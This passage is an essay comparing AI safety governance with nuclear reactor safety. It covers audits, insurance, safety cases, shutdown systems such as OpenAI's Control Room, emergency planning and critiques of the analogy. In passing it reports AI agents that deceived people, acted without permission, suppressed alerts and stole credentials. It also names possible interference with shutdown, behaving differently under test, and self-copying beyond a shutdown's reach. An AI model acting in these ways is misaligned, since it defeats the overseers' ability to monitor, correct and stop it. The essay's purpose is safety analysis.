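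OpenAI chose these assessors and does not have to renew the agreements. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits, so they would not depend on a company's goodwill. Their value will still depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors are allowed to see. Japan's regulator had legal authority to review nuclear plants, but it did not insist that TEPCO deal with the tsunami risk.

Few outsiders know enough to examine advanced AI, and those who do often depend on the companies for access. Assessors with different methods can partly make up for this. Goodfire, for example, studies what happens inside a model, which might reveal something Apollo's tests miss.

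Reviewers with their own money at stake would be less dependent on the company. Kierans and colleagues cited research that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they follow the rules. Insurance has limits too, since US law caps nuclear liability at an amount that could be far less than the damage from a major accident. But unlike the civil engineers' committee, an insurer that overlooks a serious risk may have to pay for it.

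### Requiring a safety case

The operators at Chernobyl assumed that a scram would always lower the reactor's power, and Japan's safety commission assumed that a long blackout would not happen. A safety case is meant to make such assumptions explicit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

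In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such training of the most advanced models. It treated full safety cases as a goal, because models can develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable. The guidelines also provide for written dissents, in which staff explain beforehand how a training run might go wrong. The guidelines do not cover the later use of a model. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its protections from training to release, and said that safety cases would slow its releases.

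Two years earlier, Bloomfield and Rushby had considered complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in such arguments, since people who want to launch a product tend to look for evidence that it is safe. They recommended attaching each doubt to the step in the argument that it threatens, then either answering it or openly accepting it as a remaining risk. Other people could also write opposing cases, arguing that the system is unsafe.

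They also warned that an argument can be correct and still cover the wrong hazards. In their account, modern aircraft accidents have come from incomplete safety requirements, never from a system failing to meet its specification. For example, Boeing had not properly dealt with the failure of a single sensor before the two fatal 737 MAX crashes. Similarly, thezvi doubted that completing every item on the list of risks in OpenAI's guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

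A safety case has to show how safe a system is and also how confident readers should be in the argument. The second can matter more. Let c be the probability that the argument is sound, p₁ the chance of serious harm if it is sound, and p₂ the chance if it is not. The overall chance is:

cp₁ + (1 − c)p₂

In an invented example, a developer is 95% confident in an argument that the risk is one in a million, but the risk would be one in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000. Reducing the claimed risk to one in a billion would hardly change that figure, but raising confidence to 99% would reduce it to about one in 10,000. But AI developers get their evidence mainly from tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which Bloomfield and Rushby said give very low confidence.

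They therefore favoured surrounding a model with a separate, simpler guard that engineers can check thoroughly. They compared relying on adjustments to the model itself with letting a fox guard the henhouse. A separate guard suits actions that are easy to check, such as connecting to a forbidden address. A guard that recognises a subtly dishonest answer is harder to design.

Even a weak safety case can be useful if the gaps it reveals can stop a project. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and acted without asking permission. OpenAI based the decision on tests rather than a full safety case, but it shows that unfavourable evidence can sometimes stop a release.

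A company that stops alone may fall behind its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, says OpenAI has called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

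### Preparing for a loss of control

Some of the worst suffering after the Fukushima accident came from an evacuation without proper plans for hospital patients. Stix and colleagues argued that governments and AI companies need emergency plans too, and distinguished three degrees of lost control. A deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. By these definitions, the July breach was probably a deviation.

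They expected companies and governments to give AI systems more access to important work until some system had enough ability and access to cause a loss of control. Either a model pursuing the wrong aims or an ordinary malfunction could trigger it, so correcting models' aims would not remove the danger. They thought society was highly unlikely to avoid such a threat forever, but they gave no probabilities, and their conclusion depends on access continuing to grow. They recommended specifying acceptable uses, limiting what systems can do, monitoring them and preparing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. These measures are useful even if the forecast is wrong.

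OpenAI now has a system called Control Room that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research teams don't have to build their own shutdown mechanisms. But people still have to give the order. Under its August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and staff had another 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false. If those limits still apply, deciding to stop the models could take an hour, about 100 times as long as stopping them.

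A rehearsal could test the whole shutdown process, including the decision. It could take place at night, with some alerts missing and nobody sure which agents were involved. OpenAI's agents have suppressed alerts and stolen credentials, so staff should also test whether agents could interfere with the shutdown system. Control Room can't stop a copy of a model that is running on someone else's computers.

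It is less clear who outside a company could order a shutdown. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's safeguards. A court can weigh both sides of such a request but is poorly suited to an emergency that develops within hours.

Using an emergency power to switch off an AI system suddenly might also endanger people if hospitals or power grids depended on it, much as the evacuation endangered patients at Futaba Hospital. This risk is a good reason for officials to decide in advance which services need a backup and which could continue under restrictions, because they would have even less information in an emergency.

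### How far the comparison with reactors holds

| | Power reactor | Advanced AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | Well-established physics | Limited understanding of how a model produces its behaviour |
| Response to safeguards | None | May look for a way around them |
| Location | One site | Copies can run on many computers |
| After shutdown | Keeps producing heat | Stops on the computers that are switched off |
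| Design basis | A defined set of events | No agreed set |

Some people think comparing AI with nuclear power makes AI look too safe. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use Chernobyl to argue that AI is an even harder problem, because nuclear engineers understood the physics of their reactors, while AI developers largely can't explain the inner workings of the systems they train.

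The difference is real, but good physics did not protect Chernobyl's operators, because nobody had told them about the rod defect or measured the steam effect at low power. AI developers also have an advantage: they can run a model thousands of times and often read its reasoning, while nobody can safely rehearse a meltdown. But this evidence becomes less reliable if a model recognises a test and behaves differently, which a control rod cannot do. OpenAI asks developers in its guidelines to watch for this behaviour.

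The lack of a design basis makes safety cases harder to judge. A nuclear engineer can ask whether a plant would survive the largest credible tsunami. Bloomfield and Rushby thought it might be difficult to list comparable events for AI, because so many things could go wrong. A developer could still start by requiring, for example, that a sandbox hold 1,000 cooperating agents for a week after they have stolen an administrator's password. This limit could turn out to be too low, as Fukushima's official design wave of 3.1 metres did, but outsiders could at least see it and challenge it.

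Emergency plans face a more serious difficulty if an AI model can copy itself. Japan could set evacuation zones by distance from the Daiichi plant. But if a model copies itself to computers in several countries, no single operator or government can shut down every copy, and there may be no obvious area to protect.

Other critics think the comparison is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and listed their critics' main objections. The critics argue that AI has many uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, develops quickly and unpredictably, and often comes from private companies. They also argue that experts disagree more about AI's risks than about nuclear risks.

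Hatz still defended the comparison, arguing that it can be useful even where the technologies differ. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Many of the objections concern nuclear weapons and treaties, so they apply less to comparisons with reactor accidents, which Kierans and colleagues chose partly for that reason. An engineer with a worrying test result needs someone to report it to and someone with the authority to stop the work, whether the technology is civilian or military, digital or physical.

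Any of these proposals could backfire. In a study included in Hatz's review, Stafford and colleagues modelled a race between AI developers and found that investing in safety can increase overall risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. The US nuclear regulator can refuse to license a plant with an unsafe reactor, even if its backups are excellent. Without a comparable limit on AI, a company might use better monitoring and faster shutdowns to justify releasing a more dangerous model.
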